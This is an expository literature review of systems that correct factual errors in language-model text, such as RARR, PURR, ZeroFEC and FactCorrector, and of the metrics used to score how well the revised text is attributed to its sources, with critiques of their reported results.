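Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, describe a system that corrects news summaries. It collects evidence on each claim from the original article, Wikipedia and a web search. Two language models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, read all the evidence and rate how strongly it contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. The system averages the ratings and edits the claim only if the average is above 0.5. If one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the claim stays. A claim with no evidence also gets 0.5, so the system leaves it alone.

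A third model, Qwen-Plus, extracts the claims and makes the edits, so no model judges its own output. The system can repeat the whole process up to three times.

Xie and Ni tested it on 100 summaries, of which 43 were accurate and 57 contained a small error introduced by the makers of the test set. It left all 43 accurate summaries unchanged but missed most of the errors in the other 57. On those 57, the factuality score, which a language model assigned on a scale of 0 to 100, rose only from 67 to 69. A separate entailment model's estimate of how far the summaries contradicted the correct versions fell from 72 to 69. Across all 100 summaries, factuality rose from 81 to 82. When Xie and Ni replaced Qwen-Plus with a Llama model and kept the same two judges, the system made no edits.

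These results help interpret RARR's 90% abstention rate. A system can leave all accurate text intact by almost never editing, so its abstention rate means little unless we also know what share of errors it corrects. Xie and Ni suggest lowering the threshold to catch more errors, which would also mean more changes to the text.

The comparison with RARR does not settle which approach is better. RARR's factuality scores, 60 with web search and 67 with the original article, come from an earlier paper. In the newer test, even the unedited summaries scored 81, so the two sets of scores probably aren't on the same scale.

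Human readers saw a larger improvement. Three people with training in journalism or related fields rated 50 summaries before and after correction, without knowing which version was which. The average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5, and readability barely changed. An average gain of 0.36 points across 50 summaries adds up to 18 points, which is hard to reconcile with a system that left most summaries unchanged.

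## Making the edit and reporting the evidence

When the agreement check finds a disagreement, RARR gives the passage, the question and the snippet to its editor. The editor is also PaLM, prompted with seven worked examples. Each example has a short sentence identifying the error in the passage, followed by the full corrected passage. For the passage about noses, that sentence identifies the 45-minute switching time as the error.

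PaLM writes out the whole passage again for each edit, so it could change any part of it. According to Gao and colleagues, naming the error first helps keep the new version close to the original, but the editor still occasionally made large changes. They therefore added a limit based on edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Turning "45 minutes" into "2 hours" takes seven. RARR rejects an edit and keeps the original if the edit distance is more than 50 or more than half the length of the text, so a 60-character sentence can change by at most 30 characters.

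The limit is also why RARR cannot repair a passage that rests on a false premise, since the replacement would be too large.

Gao and colleagues present a larger edit, to a passage about the song "It's My Party", as a success. The draft credited the song to Walter Gold alone, while the snippet listed four writers, and the editor put in all four names. But it also changed the publication year from 1962 to 1963 and cut the description of Lesley Gore from "singer-songwriter, producer and arranger" to "singer". The quoted part of the snippet covers neither of these changes. The edit changes more than 50 characters in total, so it is unclear how it was allowed under the limit.

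RARR handles one snippet at a time, so a reader can trace a change back to one question and one source. However, the editor never processes two sources together, so it cannot detect when a second page explains or corrects the first.

### Which step needs the larger model

Running a very large model for every step takes a lot of compute. To see where model size mattered, Gao and colleagues replaced the 540-billion-parameter PaLM with a 62-billion-parameter version, first only for writing the questions and then for editing as well. The table gives the automatic estimate of attribution before and after editing, with F1AP in brackets.

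| | Both large | Small question writer, large editor | Both small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 45.6 → 54.9 (68.1) | 45.9 → 54.6 (67.4) | 45.9 → 49.9 (64.4) |
| Reasoning chains | 37.6 → 45.1 (60.0) | 37.0 → 40.5 (55.9) | 37.0 → 38.3 (54.2) |
| Dialogue replies | 18.8 → 29.4 (43.1) | 15.8 → 28.4 (41.4) | 15.8 → 21.9 (33.5) |

The same small model wrote the questions for the last two columns, so both start from the same attribution and the difference between them comes from the editor. On all three kinds of text, the small editor raised attribution less than half as much as the large one did. On dialogue replies, it also changed more of the wording.

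On factual answers, using a smaller question writer lowered F1AP by only 0.7, less than the usual variation between runs. Gao and colleagues conclude that size matters more for the editor, but they don't discuss an exception. On reasoning chains, the smaller question writer lowered the score by about four points, and also using a smaller editor lowered it by less than two more. If the question writer misses a step in an argument, the editor has nothing to correct, however capable it is.

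### Five snippets for the reader

RARR may collect a dozen snippets, more than most readers would check, but its attribution report contains at most five. Gao and colleagues chose that limit after inspecting 30 examples by hand and finding that five snippets were enough to support a whole passage.

To choose them, RARR reuses the model that ranked the search results. That model gives a relevance score S(q, e) for any question q and snippet e. RARR then looks for the set A, of at most five snippets, with the highest value of

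Cover(A) = Σᵢ max { S(qᵢ, e) : e in A }

For each question, the formula takes the score of the best snippet in the set, then adds up those scores. RARR tries every possible set, which is practical because ten snippets give only 252 sets of five.

Suppose that the report had room for two snippets, and that the scores were these:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet a | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
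| Snippet b | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Snippet c | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Snippets a and c together score 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 = 2.40. Either pair that includes b scores 1.85, so RARR leaves b out, although b is the best match for the first question. If the editor changed a date because of b, the reader gets the new date without its source. Snippet a is nearly as relevant to the first question, but it may not mention the date.

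The formula favors relevant snippets, but these don't always support the text. If RARR rejects an edit for being too large, the snippet that contradicted the passage can still appear in the report. Gao and colleagues warn that readers may assume the report supports the entire passage, and suggest marking the parts it doesn't support. FIDES groups snippets by sentence, which makes its report easier to check.

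### Rewriting from a list of errors

Later systems organised the correction differently, including two that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compare with their own system, FactCorrector. In CRITIC (Gou et al., 2024), a language model writes a search query and revises its answer using the results. It repeats this with access to its earlier revisions, then chooses the most plausible answer. RAC (Li and Flanigan, 2025) splits the answer into atomic claims, checks each claim against the documents retrieved for it, and corrects the false ones using the same documents.

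RAC can overlook a page that bears on one claim if it retrieved that page for another. FactCorrector avoids this by using FactReasoner's graph, which links every claim to all the relevant sources. It first calculates the answer's precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. If the precision is below a chosen target, it lists the claims that are probably false, with the sources linked to each, and the claims it could not verify. A language model rewrites the answer from this list, and FactReasoner scores the new version. If precision has risen, the system keeps the rewrite and may repeat the process; otherwise, it discards the rewrite and stops.

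A rewrite of the whole answer can change far more than RARR's small replacements. The rewriting prompt tells the model not to copy the original answer, which is strange for a system meant to correct text. One published example corrects an answer to a question about what a rainbow would look like if sunlight were polarised, taken from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The original answer was wrong and three sentences long, and the correction is ten sentences long and discusses the Brewster angle. In a small user study, annotators found that some corrections had dropped correct claims.

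### How the correctors compared

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the systems on three collections of about 200 answers each. VELI5 uses questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Half of its answers are popular replies written by people, and the other half were written by a language model that the researchers told to answer incorrectly. BIO contains ChatGPT biographies, and ASKHIST contains a Llama model's answers to history questions.

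They also included two simple correctors. One prompts a model to correct the answer from memory. The other searches once, using the question as the query, and prompts the model to correct the answer using only the results. The table shows the relative gain in precision (the change divided by the average of the scores before and after), averaged over four language models.

| Corrector | VELI5 | BIO | ASKHIST |
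|---|---|---|---|
| FactCorrector | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| RAC | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| CRITIC | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| One search on the question | 0.28 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| No search | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

On VELI5, correcting from memory did nearly as well as the full FactCorrector system. With Llama, precision rose from 0.78 to 0.95 without search and to 0.97 with FactCorrector. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the difference between the two methods, and for three of the four models the p-value was 0.36 or more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. These tests do not support their claim that FactCorrector significantly outperformed every alternative.

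They suggest that the models had seen similar Reddit threads in training. The errors they introduced were probably also easy to spot without a search. One of the deliberately wrong answers says that Satoshi Nakamoto, the creator of Bitcoin, stayed anonymous by using his real name and giving interviews. Biographies of less famous people are harder to correct from memory, and on BIO the search made a large difference. Without it, one of the models, GPT-OSS, lowered precision from 0.56 to 0.33.

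The ASKHIST answers were mostly accurate to begin with, and correcting them often made them worse. Across the four alternatives to FactCorrector, each run with four models, precision fell in 12 of 16 results. RAC was the main exception, with gains on two models. When most answers are already accurate, an editor that runs on all of them can introduce more errors than it removes.

FactCorrector did not lower the score on ASKHIST, but the test favoured it. FactCorrector uses FactReasoner to determine whether to keep a rewrite, and FactReasoner, running on the same language model, also produced the scores in the table. FactCorrector therefore discarded rewrites that would have lowered its score, while the other correctors had no such filter. It would be interesting to see how RAC performed with the same filter.

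The scores also depend on which model does the scoring. Precision for the same ASKHIST answers, before any correction, ranged from 0.69 to 0.89. That range is about as wide as FactCorrector's average improvement of 0.21 on VELI5.

Lengthening an answer can also raise its precision without correcting anything. An answer with six supported claims out of eight scores 0.75. If a rewrite adds seven supported claims and leaves both errors in place, the score rises to 13 out of 15, or 0.87. Growth of this size is realistic, since FactCorrector's VELI5 answers went from 8 claims to 15 on average when it ran on Mixtral.

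Correction without search was also hard to beat in a separate benchmark. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately models answered questions after applying various correction methods, averaging over several models. RARR raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.8% to 85.5%. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer without outside sources, also reached 85.5%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%, and RARR raised it to 36.8%. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give 25%, so part of the gain probably came from something other than corrected facts. CRITIC lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by nine points. These scores are for final answers and don't measure how well a method edits a paragraph.

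Checking against a small, trusted collection may work better than searching the open web. *Atomic Fact Checking Cuts Medical AI Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of a system that split medical answers into atomic claims, compared each with clinical guidelines and rewrote the false ones. The tests covered prostate cancer, radiation oncology, neurology and anonymised cases from hospital tumour boards, where specialists plan treatment together. The system detected up to 80% of hallucinations and improved answers by up to 50%, with the largest gains on the tumour board cases. Yesil does not explain how the researchers measured improvement or how often the system rewrote a correct claim, which could be the more dangerous mistake in medicine.

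### When there is no evidence either way

If the search finds nothing for or against a claim, an editor can keep it, qualify it or delete it. FIDES and RARR keep it because they edit a claim only after finding evidence that conflicts with it.

FactCorrector prompts the model to delete a claim when the search finds no evidence about it, and the scoring encourages this. If six of an answer's ten claims have support and the search finds nothing on the other four, deleting those four raises precision from 0.6 to 1.0, even if all four are true. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also report recall, but their recall score counts only supported claims, so the deletions don't lower it. Yet when Wang and colleagues checked ChatGPT answers by hand, they found that more than half of the claims the automatic search had left unsettled were true.

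None of these systems has a rule for qualifying a claim that lacks evidence, but FactCorrector does qualify claims when the evidence conflicts. In one of its worked examples, the draft gives George three siblings, and the source also gives three but then lists four names. The model answer is "Either George has three siblings, or George has four siblings." This is awkward but accurately reflects what the source supports.

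Qualifying could also mean narrowing a claim. Gao and colleagues contrast "Frozen is a scary movie" with "I got scared watching Frozen". Many people would dispute the first, while the second arguably needs no source because the speaker is the authority on it. An editor cannot safely make that change to a model's text, though, because a language model has not watched the film. For most factual writing, marking the claim as unsupported seems the safest choice, because it keeps a claim that may be true while warning the reader that it may be false.

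### Corrections that leave later sentences behind

Even a correct edit can damage a passage if other sentences depend on the words that changed. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five. The model answered that Homer has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand. RARR found an article stating that he has four fingers and corrected the number, but it kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand, which no longer follows.

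The original was wrong but consistent. The edited version has a correct first sentence, but its conclusion is still wrong and now contradicts that sentence. Its attribution score improved anyway, because the score compares each sentence only with the sources and so misses contradictions between sentences.

The editor, PaLM, may have learned this habit from its prompt, where one of the seven worked examples shows an inconsistent edit. The draft in that example says that Phoenix Mills, an Indian company, was founded in 1854 and has a history of over 160 years. The evidence gives 1905 as the founding year. The example correction changes the year but keeps "over 160 years", which will not be true until after 2065.

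Editing harms reasoning chains most, since nearly every sentence depends on an earlier one. When Gao and colleagues gave the edited chains back to PaLM and asked for a yes-or-no answer, accuracy dropped slightly for every editing system they tried, by up to 2.6%. They suspect the drop came from misleading search results and from conclusions that no longer followed from the edited steps. RARR also did poorly on mathematical explanations. One explanation relies on the false premise that removing any edge from a complete graph (a network in which every point connects to every other) splits it in two, and concludes that a graph with 13 points must have 12 separate parts. The graph has only one. Correcting the 12 to 1 would leave a false argument for a true conclusion, so the whole explanation needs to be removed.

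A system that rewrites the entire answer can carry a correction through the rest of the text. But FactCorrector's checking step would not detect a failure to do so, because its graph has no links between claims in the same answer. RAC corrects claims separately, so it seems even more prone to leaving the rest of the answer inconsistent with a correction.

Yan and colleagues also found that editing could leave scores unchanged or lower them. They report rates of "abnormal editing" of 43.75% for GPT-3.5, 35% for Gemini 1.0 and Llama 2, and 20% for Llama 3. These seem to be shares of test results, not of individual edits, since the researchers judged abnormal editing by average scores for whole datasets. In one such result, GPT-3.5 edited answers that Gemini had written, and the share of retrieved text that supported the answers fell from 0.850 to 0.835. Yan and colleagues attribute the failures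 to a checking step that missed small errors and an editor that introduced new ones. The models are old, but the results still suggest that developers should test a model on each step separately, since GPT-3.5 was the best of the four at splitting answers into claims and the worst at editing.

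## Training small models to do the editing

RARR needs a very large model to edit well, and it runs that model again for every question. A small model trained only for editing would need much less compute. The obvious way to train one requires examples that contain a wrong text, the evidence against it, and a correction that changes as little as possible, but few datasets have all three. Making these examples by hand is slow, because someone has to find evidence for each claim in a language model's output and then remove the mistakes. Most research on small editors has focused on getting around this shortage.

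### Hiding words and restoring them

Thorne and Vlachos started from fact-checking datasets, which are plentiful. These contain claims, evidence, and labels showing whether the evidence supports or refutes each claim, but no corrections. A correction had to fix the error, be supported by the evidence, and make sense without further context.

Their system, which later papers call EFEC after the initials of the paper's title, has two parts. A masker hides some of the words in a claim, and a corrector learns to restore them from the evidence. The corrector is a version of T5, a fairly small Google language model. In use, the masker should hide the words that the evidence contradicts, so that the corrector replaces them with words the evidence supports.

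The corrector can only change words that the masker hides, so a good correction depends on hiding the right ones. In a claim that the film *Ghost* came out in 1994, the masker hid almost everything except the year, so the corrector couldn't change the year to 1990. In a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign, the masker hid so much that the corrector wrote about her date of birth instead. Weak evidence also led to vague corrections. "Poldark aired on HBO" became "Poldark premiered on TV" because the retrieved passages didn't name the channel.

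Thorne and Vlachos asked people to judge 200 outputs from each version of the system. With retrieved evidence, the editor trained on ready-made corrections corrected 49% of claims, nine points more than a version trained without them that hid every word that didn't appear in the evidence. Their headline comparison, 24% against 69%, exaggerates the effect of lacking ready-made corrections. The 24% comes from a version that used retrieved evidence and a fact-checking model to choose which words to hide, while the 69% comes from giving the editor trained on corrections hand-picked evidence.

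The 40% version had trained on randomly hidden words. When the corrector trained on words hidden by the same simple masker it would later work with, the figure fell to 20%. Thorne and Vlachos think random masks gave it more varied training examples.

EFEC does badly on paragraphs and often cuts them down to a single sentence, probably because it was trained only on single-sentence claims. When Chen and colleagues ran it on 150 of PaLM's factual answers, its edits usually amounted to more than half the length of the answer.

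### Correcting without correction data

Huang, Chan and Ji (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction*, objected that Thorne and Vlachos's task required systems to alter a claim even when the evidence already supported it. They added a rule that an editor must leave supported claims unchanged. Their system, ZeroFEC, needs no training on corrections because it combines existing models that generate and answer questions.

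One of their examples is a claim that the television series *Fuller House* won't air on Netflix. ZeroFEC first picks out pieces of the claim that could be wrong, including "won't air on Netflix". It turns each piece into a question, here "Does Fuller House air on Netflix?", and answers it from the evidence. The answer is yes, so it writes the candidate correction "Fuller House airs on Netflix." It does the same for the other pieces, then scores every candidate S against the evidence E and the original claim C:

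V(S) = entailment(S, E) + overlap(S, C)

The first term is an entailment model's estimate of how well the evidence supports the candidate. The second measures how many words the candidate shares with the original claim. ZeroFEC also includes the original claim as a candidate. Its overlap is perfect, so a correction is chosen only if it gains more in support than it loses in shared wording.

A mask-and-refill editor of the EFEC type produced "Fuller House (TV series) isn't airing on HBO" for the same claim, although the evidence didn't mention HBO. Three graduate students compared the systems on 100 general claims. They judged 80% of ZeroFEC's outputs consistent with the evidence, against 41% for the mask-and-refill editor and 51% for an editor trained on about 58,000 ready-made corrections. On 40 biomedical claims, ZeroFEC scored 41% and the editor trained on corrections scored 61%. ZeroFEC's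 score rose to 63% after Huang and colleagues trained two of its components further on biomedical questions.

These tests used hand-picked evidence and single sentences. ZeroFEC took three to four times as much time and memory as other systems of similar size, because it runs several models in turn. Each candidate replaces one piece of the claim, so a sentence with two separate errors would probably still contain one of them.

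*Mask-to-Correct+* (Santra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) brings back masking but uses a large model to fill the gaps. The basic system, Mask-to-Correct, selects up to ten phrases that are relevant to the claim but different from each other, and hides them one at a time. A language model with 32 or 70 billion parameters fills each gap using retrieved evidence, and the system chooses among the results with a score much like ZeroFEC's. Mask-to-Correct+ repeats the process with four different search methods and takes a majority vote.

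It outscored both ZeroFEC and the mask-and-refill editor, but those use far smaller models. A fairer comparison is with the same large model, Qwen 2.5, prompted to correct the claim directly. SARI, a score from 0 to 100, measures how closely the words an editor kept, added and deleted match a reference correction. On general claims, Qwen scored 43.2 without evidence, 46.9 with retrieved evidence, and 50.4 when masking guided it. The vote added only 0.3 points and made the whole run almost four times as long. On scientific claims, the vote lowered the score from 41.7 to 38.5, probably because the weaker search methods outvoted the best one.

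The preference for the original wording can also leave a mistake in place. The system generated the right correction for "The Giver is a TV show", which was "The Giver is a film", but kept the original. The entailment model scored the correction only slightly higher, at 0.997 against 0.975, and this difference was outweighed by the original's perfect overlap, against 0.767 for the correction. In another case, the system changed "LinkedIn is based in Spain" to "LinkedIn is not based in Spain", which is true but doesn't give the company's location.

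Santra and colleagues report that the mask-and-refill editor took about 20 hours to train, including its search component, and then 3.7 hours to find evidence for and correct 3,882 claims. Mask-to-Correct needed no training but took 10.2 hours for the same claims. At those rates, the trained editor saves time overall after about 12,000 claims, although its corrections are worse than Mask-to-Correct's.

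### Learning to undo deliberate errors

To make training pairs for PURR, Chen and colleagues had a large language model add errors to correct text, then trained a small model to remove them. They did this because correcting text is hard for a language model, which has to find the error and replace it with the right fact. Adding an error is much easier, since almost any believable change will do.

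They started with about 6,000 questions on various subjects and ran a web search for each. A relevance model sorted passages from the top pages into two groups: useful evidence, limited to four passages per question, and less relevant passages. GPT-3.5 then summarised the useful passages in new words. This summary became the clean text y, which already had supporting evidence E.

Next, GPT-3.5 corrupted the summary. The prompt specified how many changes to make and told the model to describe them first, so that it planned errors that were "false but believable". One of the prompt's two examples makes John Steinbeck British and changes the publication date of *The Grapes of Wrath* from 1939 to 1937. The same example drops the Joad family's journey to California, even though the prompt forbids removing information.

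The result is a corrupted text x. Training then maximises P(y | x, E), the probability that PURR produces the clean text y given the corrupted text and the evidence E. PURR received four passages each time. If a question had fewer than four useful passages, Chen and colleagues added less relevant ones, and they found that this helped PURR ignore irrelevant evidence later.

One training example began with a question about the next coach of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. According to the evidence, the team had named Dan Campbell head coach on January 20, 2021, and he had 23 years of experience in the league, 12 as a coach and 11 as a player. The summary included the same facts. In the corrupted version, he was assistant coach and had 19 years of experience, 12 as a coach and 7 as a player.

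The false numbers still add up, because 12 and 7 make 19, so PURR can't find the error by checking the passage for consistency and has to use the evidence. It also has to change both numbers to recover the clean text. This is useful training because RARR often corrected one fact without correcting another that depended on it.

Each example cost about 4 cents, and the whole set about $250. PURR uses T5-large, which has roughly 0.7 billion parameters, compared with 540 billion for RARR's PaLM. In 2023 timings, PURR edited a passage in about 2 seconds on a single graphics card. RARR took about 40 seconds on dozens of Google's specialised chips, so the difference in computing was much greater than the twentyfold difference in time. PURR needs less computing partly because it processes all the evidence in one pass, while RARR checks each snippet separately.

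PURR also had a better combined score for attribution and preservation than RARR on all three kinds of test passage. Chen and colleagues report that on several datasets PURR outperformed GPT-3.5 prompted to do the same editing, although GPT-3.5 had created the errors PURR was trained on.

Reading all the evidence together helped PURR correct a passage about driving licences. It took the date of the first French licence from one snippet and the date of the first American one from another. But it could also mix facts that didn't belong together. One draft credited the first caesarean section to James Marion Sims, in the United States in 1846. The evidence mentioned an operation in Switzerland in 1500 and another in 1610. PURR changed the year to 1610 and the country to the United Kingdom, which the evidence didn't mention, but still credited Sims, a nineteenth-century doctor.

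### A small editor outside its subject

In 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a small editor to imitate FactCorrector, using 14,017 of its corrections to the Reddit answers in VELI5. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a 5-billion-parameter IBM model. The adapter needs one model call per correction, while FactCorrector needs one for every pair of claim and source.

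The table compares their relative gains in precision, averaged over the same four models as before.

| Test answers | FactCorrector | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| VELI5 (same source as the training data) | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Biographies | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| History questions | 0.02 | −0.10 |

The adapter kept more than half of the gain on questions like those it was trained on but almost none on biographies, and it made history answers worse. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that it "generalizes reasonably well" because most of its gains outside VELI5 were not negative. That conclusion is generous, since precision fell in four of the eight results.

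The training targets were also flawed. Annotators checked 30 of the VELI5 corrections and found that FactCorrector had fixed 67% of the incorrect claims but fully preserved only 61% of the correct ones. A model that imitates these corrections will also learn to drop correct claims.

### Training for smaller changes

PURR is also never trained to leave a sound passage alone, because every training passage contains an error. Research on grammar correction suggests that this matters. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) wanted to stop language models from polishing sentences that were already acceptable, so they trained Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, on three mixtures of sentences with and without errors. Here, precision is the share of the model's changes that were right, and recall is the share of errors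 it fixed.

| Training sentences | Share with errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 100% | 60.7 | 58.8 |
| Original mixture | 69% | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| Extra correct sentences added | 41% | 71.4 | 53.4 |

The extra sentences can be made from existing data. For a pair such as "Alice have a cat" and "Alice has a cat", Staruch and colleagues added a second pair with the correct sentence as both input and target. The same method would work for PURR, which already has clean summaries with their evidence.

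They also tried training on sentences with errors first and on correct ones afterwards. A stronger second stage made the model more cautious. At one setting, it fixed 49% of errors with a precision of 74%. Making the second stage stronger, by less than a factor of two, raised precision to 80%, but the model then fixed only 25% of errors. Because small adjustments had such large effects, a factual editor tuned this way could easily end up making almost no corrections.

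Another approach is to reward small edits directly. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to suggest changes to rude or unclear arguments. They wanted each suggestion to make sense by itself, so that a writer could accept or reject it separately. The task doesn't involve evidence or fact-checking, but the reward could also be used to train models that correct text against evidence.

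An edit passes only if it meets three conditions. It must keep the sentence's meaning close to the original, it must not make the grammar worse when applied alone, and its pattern of kept, deleted and added words must resemble human editing. The reward for a set of edits E to an argument a is

R(a, E) = α · r_arg + (1 − α) · r_edit

where r_edit is the share of edits that pass, r_arg is a rating of how appropriate the argument becomes once the passing edits are in place, and α sets the balance between them.

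With this reward, 67% of edits passed all three conditions, up from 54% before training. When the reward covered only appropriateness, 32% passed. But the model trained with the full reward made only 42% of the arguments appropriate, against 90% for the model rewarded only for appropriateness. GPT-5, prompted without special training, reached 62% on both measures. Training improved human ratings less than automatic scores. Raters gave the edits 4.42 out of 5 for resemblance to human editing before training and 4.46 after.

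Small edits can still add up to a large change. Ziegenbein and colleagues ran their editor on its own output for 11 rounds. Each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed, but the argument moved steadily away from the original. Even so, raters ranked the final version first for overall quality 82% of the time. A factual editor that makes repeated passes could drift in the same way, and readers who judge only the finished text might not object.

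Edits that can be accepted one at a time also work better for tone than for facts. If one sentence gives Dan Campbell's total years of experience, another gives his years as a player, and both need correcting, accepting only one correction leaves the passage contradicting itself. An editor that corrects facts would need to group such changes into a single suggestion.

### Do synthetic errors resemble real ones?

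Thorne and Vlachos warned that the deliberate errors in their test might not represent those in real documents. The same doubt applies to training on deliberate errors. Chen and colleagues chose types of error they had seen in language models' output, such as wrong dates, names and quantities, and swapped roles. Half of VELI5's original answers are also deliberately wrong.

PURR's results are the best evidence that training on deliberately inserted errors transfers to unintended ones. The model was trained only on errors inserted using GPT-3.5, but it corrected many of the unintended errors in text from PaLM and LaMDA. The VELI5 adapter's poor results on other subjects are evidence against such transfer, although they may have more to do with the change of subject than with the type of error.

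Both tests used text from older models, and none of these papers compares its synthetic errors with a sample of mistakes from current ones. The two may well differ, because each PURR training passage began as a summary of its evidence, so the evidence usually contains the right answer and supports everything else in the passage. PURR's training doesn't include claims that are true but missing from the search results, or arguments that rest on a false premise and need to be removed entirely, both of which can occur in real drafts.

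Some of these problems would be cheap to fix. Chen and colleagues plan to add harder corruptions to deal with misleading evidence. A training set costs about $250, so developers could make a new one whenever the model they want to correct changes. But people would first need to collect and sort that model's real mistakes, which is some of the manual work that synthetic errors were meant to avoid.

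## Measuring whether the revised text is supported by its sources

Researchers score attribution in several ways, and the choice of method can change a score more than the editing does. The methods differ mainly in whether a person or a model judges the text, and in whether each judgement covers a whole passage, a sentence or a single claim.

### Asking people

Most of these scores are based on a human judgement called AIS, short for Attributable to Identified Sources, which applies the "According to P, s" test of Rashkin and colleagues. A passage scores 1 if the evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise, so a ten-sentence passage with one unsupported date scores 0, the same as a passage with ten invented sentences. Gao and colleagues instead applied the test to each sentence and averaged the results, which gives the share of sentences with full support.

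The raters first worked out what a sentence meant from its context, without looking at the evidence. They then judged whether each snippet, by itself, supported everything in the sentence.

The guidelines for raters include a passage stating that the South Carolina Gamecocks won the 2017 NCAA women's basketball tournament, that the final score was 67–55, and that the championship game was in Dallas. Of the two snippets, one is a match report that describes the Gamecocks beating Mississippi State 67–55 to win their first national championship. The other, from a page about the tournament, gives its 2017 dates and places the Final Four in Dallas.

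Under the guidelines, only the sentence about Dallas is supported. A basketball fan would recognise the game in the match report, but the report doesn't give the year, so it could describe another championship. The passage therefore scores one third, but it would score 0 under the original all-or-nothing rule.

The guidelines allow small inferences. Raters may assume that "La Sagrada Familia" and "Sagrada Família" are the same church, but not that a snippet mentioning "Gaudi" means Antoni Gaudi. Other careful readers might allow different inferences. Three people rated each example in the pilot, but only one did in the main study, so each human score there reflects one person's judgment.

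### Replacing the rater with a model

Human ratings are too slow for everyday development, so Gao and colleagues also used an automatic estimate, auto-AIS. For a text y with sentences s₁ to sₙ and an attribution report A, it is

auto-AIS(y, A) = (1/n) Σᵢ max { NLI(e, sᵢ) : e in A }

NLI(e, s) is an entailment model's probability that snippet e supports sentence s. Each sentence gets the score of its highest-scoring snippet, and the text's score is the average over its sentences.

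An entailment model cannot judge "he is played by Bill Hayes" without knowing who "he" is, so another model first rewrites each sentence to make sense alone, a step called decontextualisation. The full rewrite would be "Doug Williams is played by Bill Hayes in Days of Our Lives". Gao and colleagues discarded any rewrite that changed the length by more than four tokens (words or parts of words). That rule would exclude this rewrite but allow "Doug Williams is played by Bill Hayes".

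The table applies the formula to the basketball passage. The scores are invented.

| Sentence | Match report | Tournament page | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gamecocks won the 2017 tournament | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| The final score was 67–55 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| The championship game was in Dallas | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The average is 0.83, far above the raters' one third. An entailment model could easily produce scores like these, because the match report gives the right team and score and lacks only the year.

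Gao and colleagues describe the correlation between Auto-AIS and human judgements as strong (0.74 over 450 cases), but they found that Auto-AIS credited some sentences that the raters had rejected. On PaLM's unedited factual answers, Auto-AIS averaged 45.6, against 35.4 from the raters. That gap is slightly larger than the 9.3 points that RARR's editing added to the Auto-AIS score. The raters' score rose by 8.0 points, so Auto-AIS's leniency did little harm to the comparison of before and after in this case.

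The correlation also depends on the text. Yan and colleagues had three annotators check 50 answers from each of three datasets. They found a correlation of 0.75 on Natural Questions, close to the original figure, but only 0.54 and 0.57 on the other two.

### Penalising useless evidence

Auto-AIS keeps only the best score for each sentence, so an extra snippet can raise the score but never lower it. A system could therefore improve its score by attaching every page it found. RARR's limit of five snippets reduces this problem somewhat, but a reader could still get one useful snippet and four useless ones.

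Yan and colleagues therefore added a measure of evidence precision, which is the share of the evidence, by length, that supports something:

evidence precision = tokens in evidence that entails at least one sentence / tokens in all the evidence

If an answer comes with three pieces of evidence of 100, 80 and 120 tokens, and only the first two support any of its sentences, its evidence precision is 180/300, or 0.6. The combined score is the harmonic mean of evidence precision and auto-AIS, which is treated as a measure of recall. Evidence precision agreed with annotators' judgments better than auto-AIS did, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.90.

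When used to evaluate editing, evidence precision counts a snippet that contradicts the text as useless, because the snippet entails none of the text's sentences. A system can therefore raise its evidence precision by leaving out the page that shows the text is wrong, even though a reader would most want to see that page.

### Counting claims instead of sentences

A sentence with four facts, one of them unsupported, gets no credit from a human rater. Scoring atomic claims gives it partial credit. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use two standard formulas, where n is the number of claims in the text and S is the number that the evidence supports:

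factual precision = S / n

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, a target set to the median number of claims per answer in each dataset. Without recall, an answer with a single supported claim would score perfectly. If K is 10, an answer with six supported claims out of eight has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6, and a harmonic mean of 0.67.

The result depends on how a model splits the text. It might keep "the Gamecocks won the 2017 tournament" as one unsupported claim, or split it into "the Gamecocks won a national championship", which the match report supports, and "they won it in 2017", which it doesn't. Gao and colleagues scored sentences because linguists have no agreed definition of a claim. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that their splitting step is sensitive to the prompt and the model. Every claim also counts equally,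 so a supported trivial claim can offset an unsupported important one.

### What the scores miss

Some sentences need two sources. Auto-AIS tests each snippet alone, so it could give the two-part sentence about Mount Rainier a low score even if two pages together fully support it. Splitting the sentence would solve this case, but it can't help when a single claim depends on two facts. If George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album were on separate pages, neither page alone would support a claim about his age when the album came out.

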